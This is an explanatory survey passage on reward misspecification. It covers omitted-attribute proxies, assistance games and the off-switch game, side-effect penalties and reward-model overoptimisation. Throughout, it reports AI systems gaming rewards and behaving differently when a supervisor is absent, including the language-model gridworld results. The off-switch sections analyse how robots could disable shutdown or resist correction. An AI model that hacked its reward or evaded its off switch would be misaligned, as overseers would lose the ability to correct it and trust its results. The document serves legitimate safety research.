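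### When goals compete for resources

The owner of the two-room robot was safe because cleaning the attic took nothing away from the kitchen. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses the opposite case, in which the things people value all draw on the same limited resources and the proxy leaves some of them out.

In their model, a list of attributes describes the state of the world, and a system changes that state to raise a proxy based on only some of them. The argument needs these assumptions:

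- People are better off when any attribute rises, and the proxy rises with every attribute it includes.
- A shared limit constrains all the attributes, so lowering any one of them makes room to raise another.
- The proxy omits at least one attribute and stays fixed.
- The system keeps optimising until the proxy is as high as it can get.

If the system settles anywhere, it must be where every omitted attribute is at its minimum. In any other state, lowering an omitted attribute a little would free resources for one that the proxy includes. The proxy would then rise, so that state could not be final.

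Losing an omitted attribute need not be a disaster, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, because people might hardly notice the loss of a minor one. They need two further assumptions to show that total value can fall below any chosen level. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and changing the world too much in any direction must lead to something either impossible or undesirable. The second assumption typically holds when extra gains in an attribute are worth less and less, or require giving up more and more of the others.

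Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

A platform might start with 2 units each of revenue and engagement quality and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. Optimisation raises the total at first, to 20 if it passes through the point where all four are at 5. But the proxy keeps rising until revenue and engagement quality are at about 7.1 and diversity and well-being are at 0. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start. The loss stops there because, in this formula, pushing diversity or well-being below zero would free no more attention.

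A shared limit is a realistic assumption for a platform that competes for people's time. Complete optimisation is less realistic, because developers stop training at some point. In this example, stopping early would have left the platform better off.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a variant of their model in which the system must leave every attribute the proxy omits exactly as it was, and the proxy values the included attributes as people do. Each gain on the proxy is then a real gain. This is difficult to arrange because someone has to protect many attributes that nobody has specified.

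Alternatively, people could update the proxy at regular intervals. This fails in the worst case, where the system ruins an omitted attribute for a negligible gain on the proxy, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Updating works if the system reduces one attribute only when this allows a gain in another. People put into the proxy the attributes that matter most to them at the moment, relative to the shared resources each one uses, let the system improve them a little, and then choose again. Each round makes things better as long as the system changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up and doesn't interfere with their corrections.

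### Scored and unscored work

Economists had studied a similar problem among employees. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill basic skills and drop whatever the tests did not measure, such as encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

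Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that opponents of paying teachers by test scores could be right even if the tests measure basic skills well and teachers respond strongly to pay. An incentive affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work. The harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker the incentives should be for other parts that compete for the same time, and the best contract may be a fixed wage. Employers can also separate the tasks, for instance by having different teachers cover basic skills and higher-level thinking.

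Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI systems. A system divides a limited budget of effort, such as computation, among several qualities of its work. People value all of them, but the evaluation scores only some. The system behaves as if it gave each quality an effective weight:

- scored quality: λr + (1 − λ)w
- unscored quality: (1 − λ)w

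Here w is how much people value the quality, and r is how much the score rewards it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the score drives the system's behaviour, rather than whatever the system has learned of people's actual goals. One could estimate λ by comparing how the system behaves with and without evaluation.

Suppose people value two qualities equally, such as the accuracy of a report and the honesty of its caveats, but only accuracy is scored. All the weights w and r are 1, the system has 100 units of effort, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal split is 50/50, which gives 7.07 of each quality and a total of 14.14.

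If λ is 0.8, the effective weights are 1 and 0.2. With square-root returns, the best split is proportional to the squares of the weights, 1 to 0.04, so about 96 units go to accuracy and 4 to caveats. The value from accuracy rises to 9.81, 39 percent above its level under the ideal split, while the value from caveats falls to 1.96. Total value falls by 17 percent to 11.77, though someone who saw only the score would think the system had improved a great deal.

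The same calculation for other values of λ shows how much the loss depends on it:

| Weight on the score (λ) | Effort, scored / unscored | Scored quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 61 / 39 | +10% | −0.6% |
| 0.5 | 80 / 20 | +26% | −5% |
| 0.8 | 96 / 4 | +39% | −17% |
| 0.95 | 99.8 / 0.2 | +41% | −26% |

Wang and Huang prove that some loss occurs whenever λ is above 0 and at least one quality is unscored. They also propose a way to predict, before deployment, which qualities a system will neglect: divide each quality's effective weight by its true weight. For example, if raters find it hard to tell pleasing answers from correct ones, the ratio for pleasing the user will be high, which predicts sycophancy.

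How much effort a scored quality gets depends on its index relative to the others, so their further claim that it gets too little whenever the score undervalues it is wrong. If the score gave accuracy a weight of 0.9 in the example, accuracy would still get about 95 of the 100 units.

### Testing the word "inevitable"

Wang and Huang describe reward hacking as "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". They derive this from the premise that any evaluation has fewer dimensions than the quality it judges. But the result comes from a further assumption in their model, that some qualities have no effect on the score. A single score can depend on every quality, and if it weighted them as people do, a system that maximised it would divide its effort among them ideally.

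They consider a version of this objection, in which one reward model judges a whole piece of work, and reply that a single score can steer a system in only one direction. But the total value they want to maximise is also a single number. A score needs to respond to each quality in the right proportion, however many numbers it contains. Real reward models very likely don't, but this is an empirical finding about reward models and does not follow from the axioms.

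The loss in the model is also a shortfall from the ideal, so a system can show a loss and still have improved. Suppose that before training the system had only 50 units of useful effort and split them evenly, for a total value of 10. If training on the score doubles its effort and moves the split to 96/4, the total rises to 11.77, so the system is more useful than before even though it neglects its caveats.

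The neglect is milder when the same effort improves several qualities, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. Wang and Huang accept this. They also exclude cases where the evaluation covers everything that matters, which they think formal verification might achieve.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue more broadly that no trained system fully satisfies even the objective it was given, because its network can't represent every possible behaviour, its training data are finite and its training stops short of the optimum. People can't specify their intentions perfectly either, so they conclude that a gap between intention and behaviour is inevitable. Because nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will turn this gap into serious harm, they want a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI.

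It is hard to dispute that some gap exists between a proxy and the intended goal, but that doesn't establish how large the gap is. An image classifier that mislabels a few pictures also has one. Not knowing where the danger begins is a reason for caution, particularly if the harm would be irreversible, but it isn't evidence that the danger is close. Wang and colleagues also use the word "inevitable" in their survey, although they present their explanation of reward hacking as a hypothesis. They credit Skalse and colleagues with a definition in which optimising the proxy strictly lowers true performance, but the actual definition requires only that the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

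### Whether more tools mean less coverage

Wang and Huang's most practical claim is that evaluation can fall behind as AI agents are given more tools, such as a web browser, a database or a program that runs code. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, namely whether the agent uses it properly. Pairs of tools add more, because the agent can misuse the output of one as the input of another. With T tools there are T(T − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of qualities grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share that anyone checks must shrink towards zero.

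If each tool and every pair of tools adds a quality to check, 10 tools create 55 qualities and 100 tools create 5,050. Evaluators who can check five qualities per tool would cover about 91 percent of them with 10 tools and about 10 percent with 100.

Not every pair of tools necessarily matters. Wang and Huang assume that a fixed fraction of pairs interact, however many tools there are. If each new tool interacts with only a handful of others, the number of qualities grows in proportion to the number of tools, and evaluation can keep up. Measuring coverage by the number of combinations checked can also be misleading, since evaluators can check the common and dangerous ones first.

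Wang and Huang then conclude that hacking gets worse without bound as coverage shrinks, but their proof assumes a steady relationship between coverage and loss, which they have not established. In the example above, with λ at 0.8 and one scored quality, the loss is 17 percent with two qualities in total, 24 percent with ten and 7 percent with a hundred. With a hundred, the score affects so little of the work that the system divides most of its effort as people would want.

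The result is different if the score's weight grows with the number of qualities. If the weight on the one scored quality is 5 when there are ten qualities, the loss is 55 percent, and if it is 50 when there are a hundred, the loss is 85 percent. This case is probably closer to training that rewards only the score, because adding unscored qualities does not weaken that reward. Wang and Huang suggest testing this directly by giving the same model progressively larger sets of tools and measuring the qualities that the evaluation leaves out, but they leave the experiment to future work.

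## Objectives that allow for their own errors

The theorems about hackable proxies assume that a system treats its reward as its whole goal. Several methods drop this assumption so that a mistake in the reward does less damage. Some make the system uncertain about its goal, which gives it a reason to check with people. Others keep the stated reward and add a penalty for disturbing things that the reward does not cover.

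### The stated reward as evidence

Suppose an engineer wants a robot to drive to a target. She expects the terrain to be grass and dirt, so she rewards the robot for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. In use, the robot encounters lava. Her reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally will drive through the lava whenever that is the shortest route.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) use this example in *Inverse Reward Design* to argue that a robot should treat the stated reward as evidence about the intended one, and should consider where the engineer designed it. She tested her reward on terrain without lava, where a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced exactly the same driving, so the robot can learn nothing about lava from her choice.

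Bayes' rule turns this into a formula:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here w̃ is the list of weights the engineer wrote, one for each feature of the terrain, and w is a list she might have intended. P(w) is how plausible w was before the robot saw w̃. φ̃ is how much of each feature the robot meets when it follows w̃ in the training environment, so w·φ̃ is how good that behaviour would be if w were the true reward. β is how good the robot assumes the engineer is at writing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written, so that a w under which all behaviour looks good gets no advantage.

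The training terrain has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever reward the engineer writes. The weight on lava therefore does not affect the fraction, and the robot's belief about that weight does not change.

A robot that is uncertain about the reward for lava can still drive through it. Suppose the robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely, and each step reduces the reward by 1. The direct path takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour takes eight steps. The average lava weight is 0, so the expected reward is −4 for the direct path and −8 for the detour, and a robot that maximises expected reward takes the direct path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the robot plan for the worst reward it still considered plausible. In the worst case the direct path is worth −14 and the detour is still worth −8, so the robot takes the detour.

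They tested this on grid maps where 5 percent of the squares were lava. The robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain. In a harder version, it received 50 numbers describing each square and no indicator for lava. It still avoided the lava when the engineer's reward was calculated directly from those numbers. It did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that could recognise only grass, dirt and targets. This was because the robot had to find weights on the raw numbers that would reproduce behaviour based on the classifier's labels, and also work out how uncertain those weights were.

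Planning for the worst case also makes a robot avoid good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that designers' mistakes are random, not systematic.

A more basic limit is that inverse reward design relies on the reward being correct in the environment where the designer tested it (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018, *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*). The CoastRunners boat circled in the same game for which OpenAI had chosen its reward, so inverse reward design would have treated the circling as evidence of what the researchers wanted.

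### Learning the goal from a person

A robot can also learn what someone wants by watching them and working out which reward would explain their behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. But a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring that person coffee, not to get coffee for itself. A person who makes coffee efficiently is also a poor teacher, because they don't explain the steps or show where the spare beans are.

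*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) addresses both problems by treating the task as a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state of the world s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and the human's preferences θ. Only the human knows θ, so the robot starts with a probability distribution over its possible values and learns more from what the human does.

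One of their examples shows why a person would want to teach the robot. The person wants paperclips and staples, with each paperclip worth θ and each staple worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Say θ is 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips. Acting alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that expects people to act as if alone would conclude that θ is between 0.5 and 1 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, worth 1, the robot concludes that the person values the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.04 on the items they make and gains 3.2 on the items the robot makes.

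*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a small user study in which people chose ingredients and a robot had to work out the recipe. Participants did better with a robot designed on the assumption that they would teach it than with one that used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Many said they had behaved in much the same way with both robots, which suggests that people teach without being asked to.

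### The off-switch game

An assistance game can also give a robot a reason to let people switch it off. A robot with a fixed goal normally has a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot with three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off.

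Suppose the robot estimates that its action has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits and the human makes no mistakes, the human allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

The human's decision contains information that the robot lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational and the robot is uncertain whether an action is good or bad, the robot's best option is always to wait for the human's decision.

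People make mistakes, though. If the human makes the wrong decision at a rate e, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

At an error rate of 10 percent, waiting is worth 5. At 40 percent it is worth 2, no better than acting at once. In general, with these payoffs, a robot that leans towards acting gains from waiting only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. The more confident the robot becomes, the less it gains:

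| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless human | Human error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

A robot should not always defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Human error does less harm in their model than it would at a fixed rate, because people in the model make mistakes mainly when little is at stake.

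Designers also cannot solve the problem by making a robot extremely uncertain about people's preferences. A robot that ignores good evidence about those preferences will be easy to correct but not very useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. However, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is fallible, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

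### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a robot can lose its incentive to obey the off switch when something has gone wrong inside it, which is when the switch matters most. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. In 10 percent of cases, the programmers have made a sign error and the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

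When θ is 1, the faulty robot estimates the value of the risky action at 54, but the action is worth −50. An order to shut down is evidence about θ, but the robot's estimate is at least 2 whatever θ is, so no order can change its choice. This case occurs 5 percent of the time and lowers the average value by 2.5. The other cases together can raise it by at most 1.9, so the human would be better off without the robot.

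Programming the robot to obey every shutdown command helps, because the human can then order the safe action followed by a shutdown, which earns 0.9 on average. But if the robot can avoid the places where the command works, the faulty version will do so and the loss returns. Rewarding the robot for shutting down is no better, because a robot that works properly will then shut itself down too.

The same failure follows from a wrong prior, meaning a wrong starting belief about what people might want. A robot that gives the truth a probability of zero can never learn it. *The Off-Switch Game* warns that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct, and its theorem does not cover such robots. Carey accepts the theorem but doubts that it helps in practice, because it requires a robot to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Reasoning about all possible values is intractable, so programmers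 will have to use approximations that may contain errors.

One proposed check for such errors has the robot obey every order for a while, then test whether its model of the human predicted those orders. If the model did not predict them, the robot obeys from then on. Carey gives a counterexample in which the robot cannot tell two actions apart and always carries out the worse one. Whichever action the human chooses looks the same to the robot, so its predictions appear perfect and it continues to do harm.

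Carey would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. The robot would also need a reason to keep the module, which Carey thinks an assistance game could provide. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a related approach, making deference a separate part of the robot's objective instead of deriving it from uncertainty.

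Another worry is that a system that has finished learning has little reason to wait for a human's decision. In the last row of the table, a robot with 99 percent confidence gains only 0.1 by waiting, even if the human never makes mistakes. Defenders of assistance games can reply that if the confidence is justified, the human would want the robot to override a mistaken order. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether this behaviour is desirable or a flaw. However, a robot that is confidently wrong, which an off switch is meant to stop, makes the same calculation and reaches the same decision.

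A robot may have reason to disable its off switch even when it is not confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes the human the only source of information about the goal. If there are other sources, the robot might disable its switch, learn from them, and decide for itself. In the example with 60 percent confidence, waiting for a human who errs 10 percent of the time is worth 5. If the robot could judge the action with a 5 percent error rate by studying records of the person's past choices, disabling the switch would be worth 5.5. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on both a system's uncertainty and where it can get information.

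Finally, the robot has to estimate how often people are wrong. If it believes that a human errs 45 percent of the time when the true rate is 5 percent, it will act at once for a value of 2 and give up the 5.5 it would get by deferring to the human. People can also look unreliable just because they know different things. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports a 2025 result that private information can lead even a robot with the right goal to resist shutdown. *Human Control* (2023) proves that, under four conditions, a robot in an assistance game will shut down when it should. Two of the conditions are that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the robot knows everything the human has observed.

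### A larger test in Minecraft

For years researchers tested assistance games only on toy problems with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried a much larger problem based on the building game Minecraft. A person builds a house from one of more than 10^400 possible plans, and the assistant can't see which. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns both players 1 point, and each incorrect one loses them 1 point.

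A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed because most of the assistant's blocks were wrong early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, because it would give the assistant a reason to stop the person from building.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from acting on it. A neural network uses the person's actions to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure like those used for chess and Go then tests sequences of actions against these predictions.

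Training used simulated people, who were difficult to make realistic. After ten minutes, real people building alone finished 80 percent of a house. Simulated people who chose nearly optimal actions finished 99 percent or more, and a model that only imitated recorded players finished 41 percent. Models that combined imitation with planning worked best and finished 75 percent. The recordings came from just five people.

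This simulated person needed 245 actions on blocks when building alone and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built about 26 percent of the house. With an assistant that had learned by imitating an expert human helper, the person still needed 241. Real people rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They were particularly impressed that when they broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero broke others that were wrong in the same way.

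The experiment shows that a system can infer a complicated goal from someone's behaviour and help with it. It doesn't test the failures that worry Carey, because the computer knew the plan during training and counted the blocks correctly. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare AssistanceZero with full training on human feedback. That would have required raters to judge single moves, such as a step to the left, and it is unclear how they could.

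They suggest applying the method to chatbots. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant completed it. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would gain nothing, because the judge would be given the real task. The assistant would therefore have an incentive to ask questions when a request was unclear. But the judge's verdict would itself be a proxy, and the assistant might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

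### Penalties for side effects

A robot does not need to know everything people value if it can avoid disturbing things unnecessarily. A robot crossing a room should go round a vase, even though nobody mentioned the vase. It should still break eggs when someone asks for an omelette. Krakovna and colleagues handle both cases by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

total reward = task reward − β × d(s, b)

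The penalty d measures how far the current state s is from a baseline state b, and β sets its weight. Going round the vase takes only a little time, so a moderate penalty is enough to protect it. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, but a large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

One possible penalty is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But then any irreversible act gets the maximum penalty, whether the robot breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead use relative reachability:

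d(s, b) = average over all states x of max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

The reachability R(s, x) is 1 if the agent is already in state x, decreases with the number of steps needed to get there, and is 0 if x cannot be reached. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline.

They tested this in a gridworld, a small world made of squares, where a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck. A slightly longer route pushes it to the side, where the agent can still move it. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting position, so the simpler penalty was the same for both, and the agent pushed the box into the corner. Relative reachability penalizes the corner more because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the box is somewhere else, so with this penalty the agent took the longer route.

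Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, replaces reachable states with achievable goals. The designer gives the agent a set of extra reward functions, which can be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is how much of the i-th extra reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then did its best. The agent's reward becomes

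R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

Suppose there are three extra goals and the agent could collect 10 on each by doing nothing now. An action lowers one of these amounts to 4 and raises another to 12. The changes of 6 and 2 add up to 8, which is about 0.27 of the original total of 30. At λ = 0.67, the setting used in most of the experiments, the penalty for the action is about 0.18.

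The method relies on different goals having a lot in common. Damaging a factory's equipment makes almost any product harder to make there, so protecting the ability to pursue arbitrary goals probably also protects the ability to pursue the right one. In one of the gridworld tests, five random goals were enough.

Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses because an agent that escapes shutdown becomes better able to achieve nearly every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. However, penalising gains also discourages useful changes that happen to open up new possibilities.

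### What to compare with

The choice of baseline can itself cause bad behaviour. Using the starting state as the baseline makes an agent resist all change, including change caused by other people. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld restaurant where a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer. An agent using relative reachability with this baseline took the sushi off the belt so that the customer could not eat it.

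Comparing the agent's effects with what would have happened if it had never acted solves this problem, but the agent may then undo the effect people wanted. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reached the end and broke. Because the vase would have broken without the agent, the penalty counted an intact vase as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back.

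Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both failures, because the agent is penalized for each change only once. But this baseline can miss delayed effects. Turner and colleagues tested an agent that would be shut down unless it disabled its off switch within two steps. One step before the deadline, doing nothing still left it time to disable the switch, so disabling it immediately barely changed the total reward it could attain. With an extra reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on and a discount factor of 0.996, that total is 250 if it disables the switch now and 249 if it waits a step. The penalty before scaling is therefore 1, whereas comparing with being shut down would make it 250. The version that learned without a model of its environment failed this test.

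The remedy is to predict what would follow over several further steps of inaction. This requires a good model of the world, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that an imperfect one can rank policies wrongly even when the reward is right. Doing nothing is also sometimes a poor standard of safety. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a car on a winding road would crash if the agent did nothing, so the penalty would not stop the agent from spilling coffee in the car.

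Scale is another obstacle, because exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impossible in environments much more complex than a gridworld. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to AI agents by replacing the calculated values with scores from weaker overseers. However, it uses the penalty to choose among an already trained agent's proposed actions, not to train the agent.

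### Language models in the gridworlds

The box-pushing task comes from AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine small tests released in 2017. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted them to text and used them to test four language models from 2025. In some of the tests, the agent sees one reward while a hidden score records whether it did what the designers wanted.

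On the box task, where the maximum was about 45 points, all four models' hidden scores were 6 to 10 points below their visible rewards. In another task, the visible reward penalizes a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always includes the penalty. GPT-5-mini averaged 28 points on the visible reward and 13 on the hidden score in that task.

Good scores could also be accidental. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well on a task that checks whether an agent avoids being switched off, but its written reasoning showed that it had walked straight into the interruption square because it mistook the square for an object to collect.

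Çağatan and Zhao had told the models which actions were available but not what the task was, so some of these failures may reflect ignorance of the goal. They tested this in a boat race by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, the intended goal. Its hidden score rose sharply, from −9 to 22. They stress that this was still below the 48 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached without being told, but that comparison is between two different models.

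They then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on four of the tasks. In the boat race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to move back and forth over one arrow, earning about 22 points of visible reward and almost nothing on the hidden score. The researchers tried a longer memory, finer feedback on individual steps, a bonus for varied output and prompts that encouraged exploration, but none of these solved the problems they were tested on.

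Çağatan and Zhao blame a lack of exploration, since the models find a nearby reward and stop looking. In the boat race, the reward itself seems just as important. The model that completed laps earned only 24 points of visible reward, so training would have done little to reinforce laps even if it had discovered them. The researchers did not try side-effect penalties or uncertainty about the goal, and they did no reinforcement learning on the box task, so we don't know whether those remedies would help language models in these gridworlds.

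### Use in leading models

No published evidence shows that developers train leading models with inverse reward design, assistance games or side-effect penalties, though companies do not disclose their full methods. In 2025 Laidlaw and colleagues described training on human feedback and its variants as the dominant approach for general assistants, and presented assistance games for language models as future work. The most similar method in common use is the penalty on drift that OpenAI applied to InstructGPT, which limits how far training changes a model's answers, regardless of their effect on the world.

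## Deciding how hard to optimise

OpenAI in effect decided how hard to optimise the reward model when it penalised drift in InstructGPT. Developers face the same decision with any measure, because a flawed measure can give good results under light optimisation but bad ones under heavy optimisation. An output can score well because it is good or because the measure is wrong about it, and a stronger search finds more outputs of both kinds. The theorems on hackable proxies show that almost any proxy can conflict with the true reward, but not how much optimisation it takes before the conflict matters.

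### Four Goodhart effects

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart effects into four kinds. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) discusses how each would appear when developers optimise a language model against a reward model.

- Regressional: the measure equals the goal plus random error, so the top scorers are partly lucky. The applicant with the best test result is probably good, but not as good as the result suggests.
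- Extremal: the measure follows the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. Longer answers may be better throughout the training data, yet a ten-page answer to a simple question is worse.
- Causal: the measure and the goal go together only because something else affects both. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative.
- Adversarial: the system manipulates the measure. Students who cheat raise their marks without learning anything.

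The regressional effect has a simple formula. Suppose the true value X and the error Z are independent, normally distributed and 0 on average. Then

expected true value = proxy score × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so a proxy score of 4 predicts a true value of 2, and the other 2 points are luck. If the error has a quarter of the variance of the true value, the same score predicts 3.2. In both cases, a higher score still predicts a higher true value. Regressional error therefore makes results disappointing but never makes further optimisation harmful, so if true quality falls with further optimisation, something else must be wrong with the measure.

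### How far a policy has moved

Researchers who want to see how the gap grows need a way to express how much optimisation has taken place. They usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a policy π has moved from the starting policy π₀:

KL = Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The sum is over every possible answer y, and the logarithm is natural. An unchanged policy has a divergence of 0. Suppose the starting policy gives each of two answers half the time. A policy that gives one of them 90 percent of the time has a divergence of 0.37, and a policy that always gives it has a divergence of 0.69. If the starting policy gives an answer only once in a thousand tries, a policy that always gives that answer has a divergence of 6.9.

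Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimise against a reward model and needs no further training of the language model. The language model writes n answers, and a program keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Plotting answer quality against the amount of optimisation would take far more human judgements than researchers can afford. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the judge and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of the labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

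As optimisation increased, the gold score rose and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted it well:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. In the best-of-n formula, α is how fast true quality rises at first, and β is how strongly the proxy's errors come to pull it down. Both depend on the reward model and its data. The values α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen for illustration, give this best-of-n curve:

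| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which takes about 147 answers. At 60,000 answers, a third of the maximum gain is lost, and at about 24 million, the result is no better than a single answer chosen at random. Ten answers provide 83 percent of the maximum gain, so a cautious developer gives up little in this example.

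Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, meaning a weaker decline. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, since reward models trained on fewer did little better than guessing. In one test, using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

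In this experiment, the larger language model did not exploit the reward model much sooner than the smaller one. The 6-billion-parameter model reached its peak gold score at almost the same divergence as the 1.2-billion-parameter model, and its proxy score overstated its gold score by about as much. However, the experiment compared only two sizes, and Pan and colleagues found that larger networks exploited some flawed rewards that smaller ones did not.

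The widely used penalty on divergence raised the language model's proxy score at a given divergence, but not its gold score. The penalty only kept the model from diverging as far, which developers could also achieve by ending training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

They also found that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing different methods. Reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, because each training step changes the policy that the previous step produced. A policy can also drift in ways that affect neither score. When the researchers compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results were more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

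Fresh feedback should postpone the decline. If developers cover the same total distance d in k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of β × d × log k. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same across stages, which the researchers did not test. Retraining the reward model also does not reduce regressional error.

The experiment measures only the gap between a reward model and the judge that labelled its data. When people do the labelling, their labels may also differ from what they want, and the curves don't show this second gap.

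The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. Methods such as direct preference optimisation train the language model directly on the comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested three of these methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, and found the same rise and fall in quality. When the limit on drift was loose, most runs peaked after a quarter of the training data. Correcting for summary length changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

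### Rare but very large errors

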